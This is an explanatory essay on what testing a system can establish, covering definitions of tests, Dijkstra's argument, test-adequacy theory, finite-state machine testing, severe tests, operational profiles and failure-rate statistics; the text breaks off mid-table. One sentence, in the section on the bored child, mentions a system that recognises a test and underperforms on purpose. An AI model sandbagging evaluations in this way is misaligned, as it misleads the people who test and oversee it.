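# Testing a system by observing its behaviour: what a test is and what it is for

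## What a test is and who wants one

Testing a system means systematically observing its behaviour to learn about it. The system may be a program, a machine, an animal or a person. Engineers test software before they ship it, schools test pupils, and psychologists set puzzles for crows. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their products, under names such as benchmark, evaluation and red-teaming (a friendly attack meant to expose weaknesses). These practices developed largely separately and use different terms, but in all of them somebody watches what a system does to learn something they don't know about it.

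A definition wide enough for all of them comes from work on teaching machines. In *The Pedagogical Pentagon*, Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink (2017) wanted a theory of how one system can help another to learn, and a teacher has to find out what the learner already knows. They define testing as the "empirical means" by which an observer learns about another system, which involves systematically watching how that system behaves in its task-environments. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) defines "evaluation" in nearly the same words, so the two terms mean the same thing here. The 2017 definition adds the task-environments, an idea that appears later in the 2016 paper as the remark that all evaluations are contextual.

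### The parts of the definition

The definition places few requirements on the observer. In 2016, Bieger and colleagues counted as evaluators both a developer who can reset, modify and rerun the system in a laboratory and a rival who may only be able to watch it operate in the world. The evaluator need not be human, since their wording is "an observing system".

A tester has to decide where the system under test begins and ends. The 2016 paper separates an agent, which has a body with sensors and actuators, from the controller that serves as its mind. If a robot drops a cup during a test of the agent, the agent has failed. Whether the controller also failed depends on the state of the gripper.

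A task-environment is a task together with the environment in which the system performs it. In the 2017 account, an environment consists of variables with their permitted values, a starting state, and functions that describe how the variables change. The task adds a standard for judging which states are desirable and which end the task in success or failure. Chess against a beginner and chess against a grandmaster have the same rules but are different task-environments, because the opponent is part of the environment.

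Neither paper explains what "systematically" excludes. Bieger and colleagues allow occasional exams as well as continual observation like a sports coach's, done openly or covertly, so the word cannot require a fixed schedule or an announcement. It probably means that the observer plans what to look at and how to record it, so that the record includes both good and bad performance. On this reading, a passer-by who sees a self-driving car run a red light learns something about the car but does not test it.

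An observer may want to know about the learner's structure (what sorts of memory or reasoning it has), its present knowledge, or properties such as robustness that emerge when it meets a situation. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how well a system did on the test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to infer the underlying abilities that produced the result. If a system solves 80% of a set of mazes, that score is its performance, while the largest maze it can reliably solve is a capability and should stay the same if somebody replaces the test mazes with easier ones. Inferring a capability takes more work because the evaluator has to know what makes one maze harder than another.

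Whatever the observer wants to learn, a test must have more than one possible result. On the 2016 account, an informative task-environment allows several behaviours that vary with the property being tested. The best place to look for one is probably near the limits of what the system can do. If every pupil in a class can complete an arithmetic paper without a mistake, the teacher learns almost nothing from it about which pupils are better at arithmetic.

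### Inputs, outputs and a verdict

In *Testing System Intelligence* (2023), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis describes a test in symbols. A system S sits in a test context C, which determines what goes in and what the experimenter can see coming out. Given the input x, the system in that context yields the output y, written `y = C[S](x)`. A success criterion P(x, y) is true when y is a successful output for x. The test also needs a generator, which supplies test cases, each of them one value of x, and an oracle, which evaluates P for each case and delivers a verdict. "Oracle" is the software engineers' word for the verdict rule, the rule or judge that decides whether a behaviour counts as correct. A behaviour that the rule counts as wrong is a failure.

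One of Sifakis's examples is a program that labels photographs "cat" or "dog". S is a trained neural network. C is the software around it, which shrinks each photograph to a fixed size, passes it to the network and prints the label with the higher score. The criterion P(x, y) holds when the label y names the animal in the photograph x. The generator picks 200 photographs from a collection, and under the verdict rule a person compares each photograph with its label.

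If this person finds 194 labels right and six wrong, the claim "S satisfies P" is false in Sifakis's sense, which requires P to hold for every possible test case. One wrong label would have been enough to refute it. The weaker claim that the program gets about 97% of photographs right may still be true, but that depends on how the generator chose its 200. If only C changes, so that the software crops every photograph to its central square, the network stays the same, but some labels change because the cropping cuts off some of the animals' ears.

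The verdict rule in this example is less simple than it looks, because a photograph of a cat and a dog together has no correct label under P, and neither does a photograph of a fox. Sifakis wants human judges to apply unambiguous and justifiable criteria. He thinks there are none for conversation with a language model, and concludes that tests of such a model yield no objective evidence. This conclusion is plausible for requests for advice, but too strong for everything a language model does. Many requests have an answer that anyone can check, and Sifakis himself makes an exception for parts of language with a rigorous semantics.

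Many AI systems also respond differently to the same input each time, and a single y and a true-or-false P capture this variation poorly. Burden therefore writes the response of a system π to a task instance μ as a number R(π, μ) that may vary from trial to trial, and defines the performance of π on μ as the expected value of that number, ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]. An agent that solves a maze in seven of ten attempts has an estimated performance of 0.7 on that maze. R may also be a list of numbers, such as one for performance and one for safety.

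Bieger's definition of a test is wider than Sifakis's in that it requires only observation, not intervention. In Sifakis's account, a generator applies test cases to the system. Yet one of his own examples of a system under test is the Solar System, with Newton's theory as the property to check, and astronomers observe the planets without applying any inputs to them. Bieger's definition covers this example.

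### Proofs, training and the inside of the machine

A proof can cover all cases at once. Verification, as Sifakis describes it, works on a model of the system's whole behaviour and can settle a claim such as "every state of this system is safe". A test can refute that claim by finding one unsafe run, but it can establish the claim only if the observer can try every case, as with a circuit that has no memory and a finite set of inputs. A circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, which a machine can try in a moment. When there are too many inputs to try, a finite number of observations supports only a weaker claim. A proof applies to the model, so somebody still has to check whether the built system matches it. Sifakis wrote in 2023 that a practical model of a neural network's whole behaviour was out of reach.

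In the 2017 scheme, training puts knowledge into the learner and testing gets information out of it. One session can do both, and a teacher who is short of time may have to combine them. But if a system learns during a test, the results no longer quite describe it afterwards. The 2016 paper allows for this by treating performance as a function of the task, the system, and what the system knows at that moment. For example, a chess program that learns as it plays might lose the first ten games of a match and win the next ten, so its 50% average would not reflect its performance at either stage.

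Researchers disagree on whether looking inside a system counts as testing, and Bieger's two papers differ in emphasis. In 2016, Bieger and colleagues accepted both black-box testing, which looks only at the system's inputs and outputs and what follows from them, and white-box testing, which may also look at the internals. They wrote that white-box testing helps with debugging, finding weak points and assessing understanding, but preferred black-box testing for a fair comparison between a human and a machine. In 2017, they based testing on an "outside" view of behaviour and left the insides of a learner to a theory of learners. Sifakis holds that, in the present state of knowledge, only black-box testing can be applied to neural networks. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, count interpretability, the study of what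 goes on inside a trained network, as a form of testing.

Some of this is a disagreement about words. In the 2016 paper, "white-box" means that the tester can see inside the system. Sifakis means that the tester has a model of the system, such as source code in a high-level language, and can reason from it about which cases to try. A neural network can be a white box in the first sense and a black box in the second, because its developer can read every weight and still have no such model. Sifakis grants that one can compute a simple network's output from its weights, layer by layer, but the complexity of the structure and the nonlinear functions at its nodes prevent this from yielding a usable model.

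Kovařík and colleagues instead define testing by where its information comes from. They set it apart from formal verification, mathematical proof and informal reasoning about a design. A method counts as testing if its information about some critical properties comes mainly from observed behaviour. Much interpretability work fits this definition. A researcher who wants to know which part of the cat-and-dog network responds to floppy ears will typically run the network on many photographs and record the activity inside it. The researcher is running test cases with added instruments. Reading the weights of a network without ever running it is more like studying a blueprint, and it is not a test under the 2017 definition because there is no behaviour to observe. The most useful boundary seems to be whether the system is run, because this lets the tester use any instrument and still keeps testing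 distinct from reasoning about the design.

### The tennis player and the bored child

Two examples in the 2016 paper don't quite fit the definition. In one, an observer can judge a tennis player by the final score or by watching the match. Strictly, someone who reads the score afterwards has observed only a trace of the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Bieger and colleagues accept the trace as a basis for evaluation, but add that final results are much easier to look at and potentially much less informative.

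A tennis score leaves out more than people may realize, since a player can win more points than her opponent and still lose the match. In Sifakis's terms, the observer chooses y. P can only be about winning and losing if y is the score, but it can be about the backhand if y is the whole sequence of strokes. A club that wants to fill a place in its team may need only the scores, but a coach can't tell from them what a player needs to improve.

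The other example is a child alone in a room with a multiple-choice IQ test, who may tick the boxes to make a pleasing pattern and so get a low score. This is a test by the definition, since an observer has set up a task-environment and recorded behaviour in it, and has even learned that the child likes patterns. But the observer cannot infer the child's intelligence from the score without assuming that the child was doing the intended task, and putting a system in a task-environment does not make it do the task. The 2017 paper lists the rival explanations of a poor result: the learner lacks the skill, misunderstood the instruction, or did not care to do well. Burden's example of a dog that scores nothing on a human intelligence test adds another explanation, which is that the dog cannot read the questions.

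The observer can offer the child a reward for right answers, or can look at the ticks and try to work out which task the child was doing. Machine-learning researchers use a technique called inverse reinforcement learning to infer goals from behaviour. The 2016 paper points out that inferring a goal this way requires assuming that the system is reasonably competent at pursuing it, while inferring competence requires assuming the goal. Behaviour alone does not determine both, so every score depends on some assumption about what the system was trying to do. The child at least is not trying to mislead anyone, unlike a system that recognises the test and underperforms on purpose.

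### One model, two scores

The definition's clause about task-environments matters in practice to anyone who quotes a test result. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for the same language model on the day of its release, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must discover the goal by exploring. To play them, a language model needs a harness, a program that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves, and controls how much of the past it can see at each turn.

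The two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and it condensed long histories instead of relying on the model's notes. The headline figures also differ in how much the model reasons before acting, but this does not explain the gap. At the "max" reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, respectively. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

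OpenAI, which makes Astra, had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a harness that raises its model's score, but the Astra runs, which ARC Prize itself reports, are consistent with this result.

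In Sifakis's notation, S, P and the games stayed the same and C changed. A model's memory features could also reasonably be counted as part of the model, in which case ARC Prize tested two systems in one context, and the 99.9% belongs to Astra together with its memory features. Either way, that score is not a property of the model alone. ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models under the same minimal interface and the other to measure how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. Someone choosing between companies' models has reason to care about the 62.7%, while the 99.9% is closer to what a customer would get, since OpenAI runs its own products with both features on.

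Mixing the two leads to plain mistakes. The press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW later pointed out, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admitted that it had printed the comparison without that caveat. In the Standard harness the gain was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still large.

A score also depends on the rule used to judge the behaviour. ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by how few actions it needs compared with a human baseline. Humans can solve all of its games, but OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones.

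### Who tests, and what for

Bieger and colleagues named four kinds of observer in 2016: the designer who wants to improve the system, the user who wants to know what it can do, the teacher who wants to know what it has learned, and the adversary who looks for something to exploit. These roles can overlap. A designer and an adversary may run the same test to find the same weakness, one to fix it and the other to exploit it. Companies also pay their own staff to play the adversary.

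Regulators also want tests, but often have somebody else carry them out. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to test them. These include systems that employers use in recruitment and systems that control safety functions in medical devices. In the consolidated text of July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the purpose of testing is to identify the most suitable measures against risk and to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The provider may test at any time during development and must test before the system goes on the market or into service. Testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider has to set the verdict rule before getting the results, and a threshold can be a success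 rate below 100%. The article does not specify how high the threshold should be, only that it must suit the system's intended purpose.

None of this binds anyone yet, because the EU postponed the duty through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026. According to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule covers systems for public authorities.

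| Observer | What the observer wants to know | Control over the system and the test | What the observer does with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Where the system falls short, and which part of it is to blame | Usually full: can reset, alter and inspect the system | Repairs or redesigns it |
| User | Whether it does the user's own task well enough, and in which situations | Little over the system, more over where to use it | Adopts it, limits its use or turns it down |
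| Teacher | What the learner knows now, and whether it has understood a concept | Chooses or shapes the task-environments | Picks the next lesson |
| Adversary | Which weaknesses an outsider can exploit | Often none beyond ordinary access | Attacks the weak points and avoids the strong ones |
| Regulator (EU AI Act, Article 9) | Whether a high-risk system performs consistently for its purpose, and what measures its risks call for | Indirect: the provider runs the tests under legal rules | Holds the provider to the Act's requirements |

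## What a finite number of observations can establish

Most people who test a system want to know how it will behave in situations that nobody has tried yet. A customer who gives a translation program twenty old letters, for example, cares about the letters she will send next year. There is a sceptical argument, an application of the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction, that the old letters tell her nothing about the new ones:

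1. The claim that matters covers every situation the system could meet.
2. The tester observes only finitely many of these situations.
3. Nothing links the system's behaviour in the observed situations to its behaviour in the others.
4. So no passed test supports the claim.

The conclusion is slightly too strong even if the premises hold, because a pass does rule out a failure in the case tried. But that gives little reassurance if the tester has tried only a thousand cases out of billions.

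Testers can sometimes check every case by narrowing their claim. In the newsletter post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne gives the example of a function that works on dates. A tester who claims only that it works within 10,000 years of today has about 7.3 million dates to check, which a computer can do in seconds. However, few systems have so few inputs. Even a circuit that just adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

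### Dijkstra's multiplier

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made the same kind of calculation about a machine at his university in Eindhoven. According to its documentation, the machine had a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers, which makes 2^54 possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester who can do a billion a second needs only about seven months, but ten more bits of input multiply that time by about a thousand, which gives the adder's 585 years.

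A multiplier circuit will carry out almost none of its possible multiplications in its lifetime, but Dijkstra argued that we should want all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to do. A programmer also wants to think about "the product" without worrying about which numbers go into it. But a tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that the tester has to examine the circuit's internal structure and use it.

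Dijkstra ends this discussion with a corollary, his famous remark that testing a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, take it as an attempt to persuade readers that testing is not an acceptable approach. Dijkstra did want programmers to demonstrate that their programs are correct, but his argument is narrower than the remark suggests, because it concerns mechanisms whose structure the tester ignores.

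Knowing how a system is built can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs. A common design for a 32-bit adder is a chain of 32 one-bit stages. Each stage takes two bits and a carry from its neighbour, so it has only eight possible inputs. An engineer who can test each stage separately has 256 cases to try instead of 2^64, and a short proof then shows that a chain of correct stages adds correctly.

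Proofs have weaknesses too. A post by egdaylight on the history of computing quotes Dijkstra as saying that one can never guarantee that a proof is correct either. Wayne adds that a proof only shows that a program conforms to its specification, which may be wrong.

### What could link the cases

The sceptical argument depends on its no-link premise. Without it, seeing only a few cases is no more worrying for a tester than tasting only one spoonful of soup is for a cook. But anyone who rejects the premise has to replace it with something. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, credits the computer scientists Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand with the point that a tester can get from finitely many observations to a conclusion about infinitely many cases only with a hypothesis that already covers them all.

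There are three common grounds for drawing conclusions about untested cases from tested ones. The tester may draw the cases at random from actual use, may have reason to think that the cases within a group behave alike, or may know that the system belongs to a limited class of possible systems.

Random drawing is the only one of these methods that requires no knowledge of the system. If each situation is as likely to appear in the test as in use (engineers call these likelihoods the operational profile), a system that often fails in use will probably also fail in the test. The result indicates how often the system fails but can't rule out failure in some rare case, which may be enough for the customer with the letters.

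Dijkstra had a reason not to be satisfied with a frequency. Large programs consist of many components, and if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. With 500 components at 99% each, that is less than 1%. So a frequency that sounds good for one component can be useless to somebody building a large program from many such components.

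### When cases in a group behave alike

Grouping is meant to let a tester try one member of a group and skip the others. Goodenough and Gerhart built the first well-known theory of testing around a related idea in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, which seems to contradict Dijkstra.

Let D be the set of all inputs, and let OK(d) mean that the program handles the input d correctly. A test T is a set of inputs from D, and it succeeds if OK holds for every member of T. The tester also has a criterion C, a rule about which sets of inputs count as thorough tests. Goodenough and Gerhart defined two properties of such a rule, which Bougé puts into logical notation. In words they are:

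- C is reliable if all the tests that satisfy it agree, so that either all of them succeed or all of them fail.
- C is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test that satisfies C fails.

Suppose C has both properties and one test satisfying C succeeds. If the program were wrong on any input, by validity some test satisfying C would fail, and by reliability all of them would. But one has succeeded, so the program is correct on every input.

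It is hard to know that a criterion has both properties. For example, a program that sells museum tickets should charge half price for children under 12, but the programmer has written "12 or under", so the program is wrong only for age 12.

Suppose the criterion requires one age below 10 and one above 20. Every such test succeeds, so the criterion is reliable, but it isn't valid because no such test can find the mistake. If it instead requires one age below 12 and one from 12 upwards, it is valid but not reliable, since ages 8 and 40 succeed while 8 and 12 fail. A criterion that requires exactly 11 and 12 is both. But to know this in advance, the tester would have to know that if the program is wrong anywhere, it is wrong at one of these two ages. Suppose the program also charges pensioners the wrong price. The criterion is still reliable and valid at first, because the test of 11 and 12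 fails. Once the programmer corrects the mistake at 12, however, the test succeeds even though pensioners are still charged the wrong price, so the criterion is no longer valid.

Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, examined this theory and tried to refine it. According to Zhu and colleagues, one of their objections is that the two properties are not independent, because every criterion has at least one of them for any given program. If a criterion is not reliable, the tests that satisfy it give different results, so at least one fails, and that is enough to make the criterion valid. Having only one of the properties is therefore no achievement. A criterion generally can't have both, and Zhu and colleagues cite a 1976 result by William Howden that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements.

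Weyuker and Ostrand proposed looking at groups of inputs instead. They called a group "revealing" if the program is right on every input in it or wrong on every one. One test per revealing group is enough if the groups together cover all the inputs.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) shows what it takes to form groups of inputs whose members all behave alike. It sorts inputs by both the output the specification requires and the output the program gives. The ticket program then has four groups: half price required and given, full price required and given, and the two mismatches. The program is correct if and only if both mismatch groups are empty. A tester who tries ages 8 and 40 has found a member of each matching group, but she has learned nothing about whether the mismatch groups are empty. To show that they are, she has to reason about the program,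 and that reasoning would prove the program correct without the tests.

One pass per group amounts to a proof if the groups are perfect, but in an imperfect group one pass doesn't settle the other cases. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants certainty, though it seems less serious for someone who wants a good bet. A tester who knows that programmers often get borders wrong has a reason to try 11 and 12, and can reasonably worry less about the difference between 30 and 31.

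It is risky to assume that a neural network will handle all the inputs in a group alike. Sifakis pointed out in 2023 that adversarial examples break this assumption. These are inputs altered so slightly that a human judge cannot see the change. The original and the altered version therefore belong in the same group, but the network gets one right and the other wrong. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, reports a similar problem with automated driving. Testers often assume that a car that copes with a difficult scene will also cope with an easier version of it, such as the same junction with fewer cars. He cites simulation experiments in which AI drivers did not behave this way.

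### A machine with a known number of states

The remaining way to link the cases is to know in advance what sorts of system one might be dealing with. Two points determine a straight line, so if a tester knows that a program computes a·x + b for some fixed a and b, two different inputs are enough to check it for all x. (Learning theorists study the number of examples that suffice to single out a concept from a known class, under the name "teaching dimension".)

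The mathematician Edward Moore worked out what experiments can establish about finite-state machines in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its present state and next input determine its output and which state it enters. Moore proved that for any experiment on such a machine, there is a different machine that would have given the same results, because it could have additional states that matter only after the experiment is over. An experimenter who knows nothing about the machine therefore cannot identify it by experiment. But Moore also showed that if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states, a finite experiment can identify the machine, under some further conditions.

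In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978), Tsun Chow turned this into a method for testing software against a design. The tester has a specification with n states, no two of which are equivalent. She assumes that the real system has at most m states and that she can reset it. The method has three steps:

1. Find a sequence of inputs that reaches each state, and extend it by every possible input, so that the sequences together use every transition in the design.
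2. Find a set of inputs, or input sequences, whose outputs distinguish every state from every other.
3. Run each sequence from step 1 followed by each one from step 2. If m is larger than n, also insert between them every sequence of up to m − n inputs.

If all outputs agree with the specification, the system is equivalent to it for input sequences of any length.

A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, coin and push. A coin always produces a beep and leaves the turnstile unlocked. A push on the locked turnstile produces "blocked" and leaves it locked, while a push on the unlocked one produces "opens" and locks it again. Only a push distinguishes the two states, because a coin produces a beep in both.

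With m = n = 2, the sequences from step 1 are the empty sequence, coin, push, coin-coin and coin-push. Adding a push to each gives five tests, but two of them are the beginnings of longer ones. The remaining three are the first three rows of the table.

| Inputs after a reset | Output of the specified turnstile | Output of a turnstile that stores a second coin |
|---|---|---|
| push, push | blocked, blocked | blocked, blocked |
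| coin, coin, push | beep, beep, opens | beep, beep, opens |
| coin, push, push | beep, opens, blocked | beep, opens, blocked |
| coin, coin, push, push | beep, beep, opens, blocked | beep, beep, opens, opens |

Suppose a real turnstile with at most two states passes the first three tests. Let A be its state after a reset and B its state after one coin. The turnstile blocks a push in A and opens when pushed in B, so A and B are different, and it has no other states.

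The tests now determine every transition. A push in A leads to a state in which the next push is also blocked, which must be A. A coin in A leads to B by definition. A coin in B leads to a state in which a push opens the turnstile, which must be B. A push in B leads to a state in which the next push is blocked, which must be A. All four transitions and their outputs match the specification, so these eight inputs establish how the turnstile will respond to any sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

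The last column of the table shows a turnstile for which the limit is wrong. It has a third state, in which it has stored a second coin, so two people can go through, but it still passes all three tests. For m = 3, Chow's method needs six sequences with 22 inputs in total, including the one in the last row, which exposes the fault. With two possible inputs, each further state roughly doubles the number of sequences. With twenty, each would multiply the number by about twenty.

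A digital device with 100 bits of memory has at most 2^100 states, but that limit is too large to be useful. In practice, someone who knows how the engineers built the system has to set a lower limit by judging how many additional states a mistake could plausibly have created.

Other methods need a similar judgement. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) accept a finite set of data as establishing that a program is correct, provided the program is "not pathological". Bougé describes their approach as testing a whole neighbourhood of programs, any of which might be the real one. The value of the result depends on whether the real program is in that neighbourhood, which the tests can't show.

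### Severe tests

Most testers would settle for some support short of proof. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo offers a way to say how much support a pass gives. On her account, a claim has passed a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. The idea of a severe test comes from Karl Popper, but Mayo ties it to error probabilities, which a statistician can often calculate.

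The same test can be severe for one claim and worthless for another. If the ticket program charges the right price for ages 8 and 40, that is excellent evidence that the programmer has not swapped the two prices, because a program with that mistake would have failed, but it is no evidence that the border between the two prices is in the right place.

The three turnstile tests are as severe as possible if the turnstile has at most two states, because every wrong machine of that size fails at least one of them. But if a third state is possible, they are not a severe test of the claim that the turnstile never stores a second coin.

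A random sample can support a limit on how often a system fails without showing that it never fails. Suppose a system handles 300 randomly drawn cases without a failure. If it failed in 1% of uses or more, the sample would have had at least a 95% chance of containing a failure, so the claim that it fails in fewer than 1% of uses has passed quite a severe test. The claim that it never fails has not, because a system that fails once in a million uses would almost certainly have produced the same record.

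Severity doesn't remove the assumptions, because to say what would have happened if the claim were false, the tester needs some idea of how it could be false. Bayesian critics such as Colin Howson have also objected that severity leaves out how plausible the claim was to begin with. For example, if only one in 1,000 of a workshop's components is sound, and a test passes every sound component and fails 95% of the others, about 50 bad components will pass for every good one. A component that has passed is therefore still about 98% likely to be bad.

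Mayo replies that such a figure describes a draw from a batch, not how well the test has probed this particular component. The 98% seems more useful to someone deciding whether to install the component, provided she knows the workshop's record. A new kind of system often has no such record, and then the tester can at least work out the severity of the test.

### Can tests of AI only refute?

Sifakis claims in his 2026 paper that behavioural properties of AI "can only be refuted". He argues that engineers can only test neural networks, and that tests can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence. He defines behavioural properties as those that one can define by a system's observed inputs and outputs, and divides them into safety, security and usefulness.

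This seems right for safety as he defines it. "The system never enters a dangerous state" is a universal claim, so safe runs could prove it only if we also assumed something like Chow's limit on the number of states. Nobody has a usable limit of that kind for a large neural network.

But usefulness, on his list, includes performance, such as whether the system is fast enough. "It answers 99% of requests within two seconds" is a claim about frequency, so a single slow answer does not refute it. No finite record can strictly refute it, since even a system that meets the standard could give fifty slow answers in a row by bad luck. A record of randomly drawn requests can still make the claim very hard to believe or give it good support, by the same reasoning in both cases. So "can only be refuted" is wrong about such claims, which a finite record can support but not strictly refute.

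Sifakis was more careful in 2023, when he applied the restriction only to safety and security. He accepted that clinical trials give statistical evidence that a vaccine works, even though nobody has a detailed model of the population. He also called statistical validation the only realistic approach for AI systems.

The 2026 paper itself calls for failure rates of about 10^-8 per hour in safety-critical tasks, which is also a claim about frequency. Testing alone can hardly support a rate that low, because it would take hundreds of millions of hours without a failure. The obstacle is the testing time required, since the same method can support a rate of one failure in a thousand hours after a few thousand hours without a failure.

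Tests can settle some claims outright. If a language model writes one correct proof of a theorem, we know that it can prove that theorem. Likewise, one failure shows that a program has a bug, which is why Dijkstra could say that tests show the presence of bugs.

Sifakis makes a stronger objection when he asks where the sample comes from. Statisticians know how to choose volunteers who represent a population, but he sees no comparable method for choosing driving scenarios. He thinks miles driven in simulation have no value as evidence until somebody explains how they correspond to real miles. He also finds it hard to imagine what adequate coverage would be for questions to a language model. If he is right, a tester may correctly calculate a failure rate for a mixture of situations that no user will ever meet. When a system is already in use, testers can partly avoid this problem by sampling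 from the record of what people have asked it to do.

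## Testing to gain confidence that performance is good enough

Someone who asks whether a system is good enough seldom needs it to be perfect. The customer with the letters can accept an occasional bad translation, as long as she knows roughly how often to expect one. A tester can give her an upper limit on the failure rate for her intended use and say how well the tests support it, for example "in letters like yours, the program gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong, with 95% confidence".

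The tester also has to choose a unit for measuring reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest failures per hour for a system that controls a dangerous process all the time. They prefer the probability of failure per demand for a reactor's emergency shutdown system, because it acts only when something else goes wrong. For flight-control software, a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing.

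### Testing in proportion to use

A failure rate is an average over situations, so the tester has to know how often each situation comes up, which is called the operational profile. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gave developers a systematic way to work it out. In slides on a system that handles telephone and fax calls, Musa (1999) gives a probability of 0.18 to one kind of voice call, 0.17 to another and 0.15 to a fax. A tester who draws 300 cases from this profile will run about 54, 51 and 45 of these, and the rest in proportion. If she runs out of time halfway, she will at least have run the most tests on the most common operations.

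The US Department of the Air Force (DAF) takes a similar approach but doesn't use probabilities. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing checks whether an aircraft meets its technical specifications, while in operational testing representative personnel use it under conditions as close as possible to combat.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how a test can mislead when its mix of cases differs from the mix in actual use. A program that labels cats and dogs gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right, and its maker has promised German customers 90% accuracy overall. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%, so the program meets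 the promise even though the second tester's result falls below 90%.

Both testers could correct their results by weighting cats and dogs by their shares in Germany, but this reduces precision. The first tester saw only 100 dogs, and dogs make up three-sevenths of the corrected figure. That figure has a margin of error of about ±3.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with ±1.8 for 1,000 animals picked at random.

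For a driverless train, the tester would need to know how often there are tight curves, signals, road crossings, rain and people near the line, and how often these occur together. Wiesbrock proposes starting from an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. The ontology divides all situations into classes, such as a regional line with a tight curve in the rain. He then assigns each class a probability and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON.

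Nobody could fill in all those probabilities by hand. Instead, the modeller states how common each property is by itself and uses a few parameters to describe how one depends on another (for example, fewer pedestrians when it rains). Algorithms then compute a full distribution that fits this information. A tester can draw new cases from the distribution or use it to reweight old results.

Wiesbrock wants the modeller to keep dividing the classes until the system is likely to have the same failure rate throughout each one. He asks for less than Weyuker and Ostrand, who required the system to handle either every case in a group correctly or every case incorrectly, but he admits that modellers can hardly meet even this weaker requirement systematically. He thinks any approximation to the real mixture of cases is better than none. That may be true for estimating overall accuracy, but it seems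 less safe for rare hazards. If people are on the track at dusk ten times more often than the model assumes, the tester will hardly try such cases, and the calculated failure rate will probably be too low.

Even when the profile is correct, the average result can hide poor performance for some people. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may fail to detect a person on the track in no more than about one case in 10^8. It fails to detect people with light skin once in 10^10 cases and people with dark skin twice in 10^8. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, but the system fails 200 times as often for people with dark skin. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately, so the tester needs enough cases from each.

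### What a run of passes shows

Suppose the tester can draw cases from the right profile. Each case fails with the same probability p, and the outcome of one case tells her nothing about the next once p is known. One case passes with probability 1 − p, so n cases all pass with probability

(1 − p)^n

She wants n to be large enough that a system with an unacceptable p would probably have failed at least once. If she rejects failure rates of 1% or more and accepts a 5% risk that such a system passes every test, she needs 0.99^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is 298.07, so she needs 299 passes with no failures.

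When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and that of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n passes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Limit on the failure rate | Passes needed for 95% confidence | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
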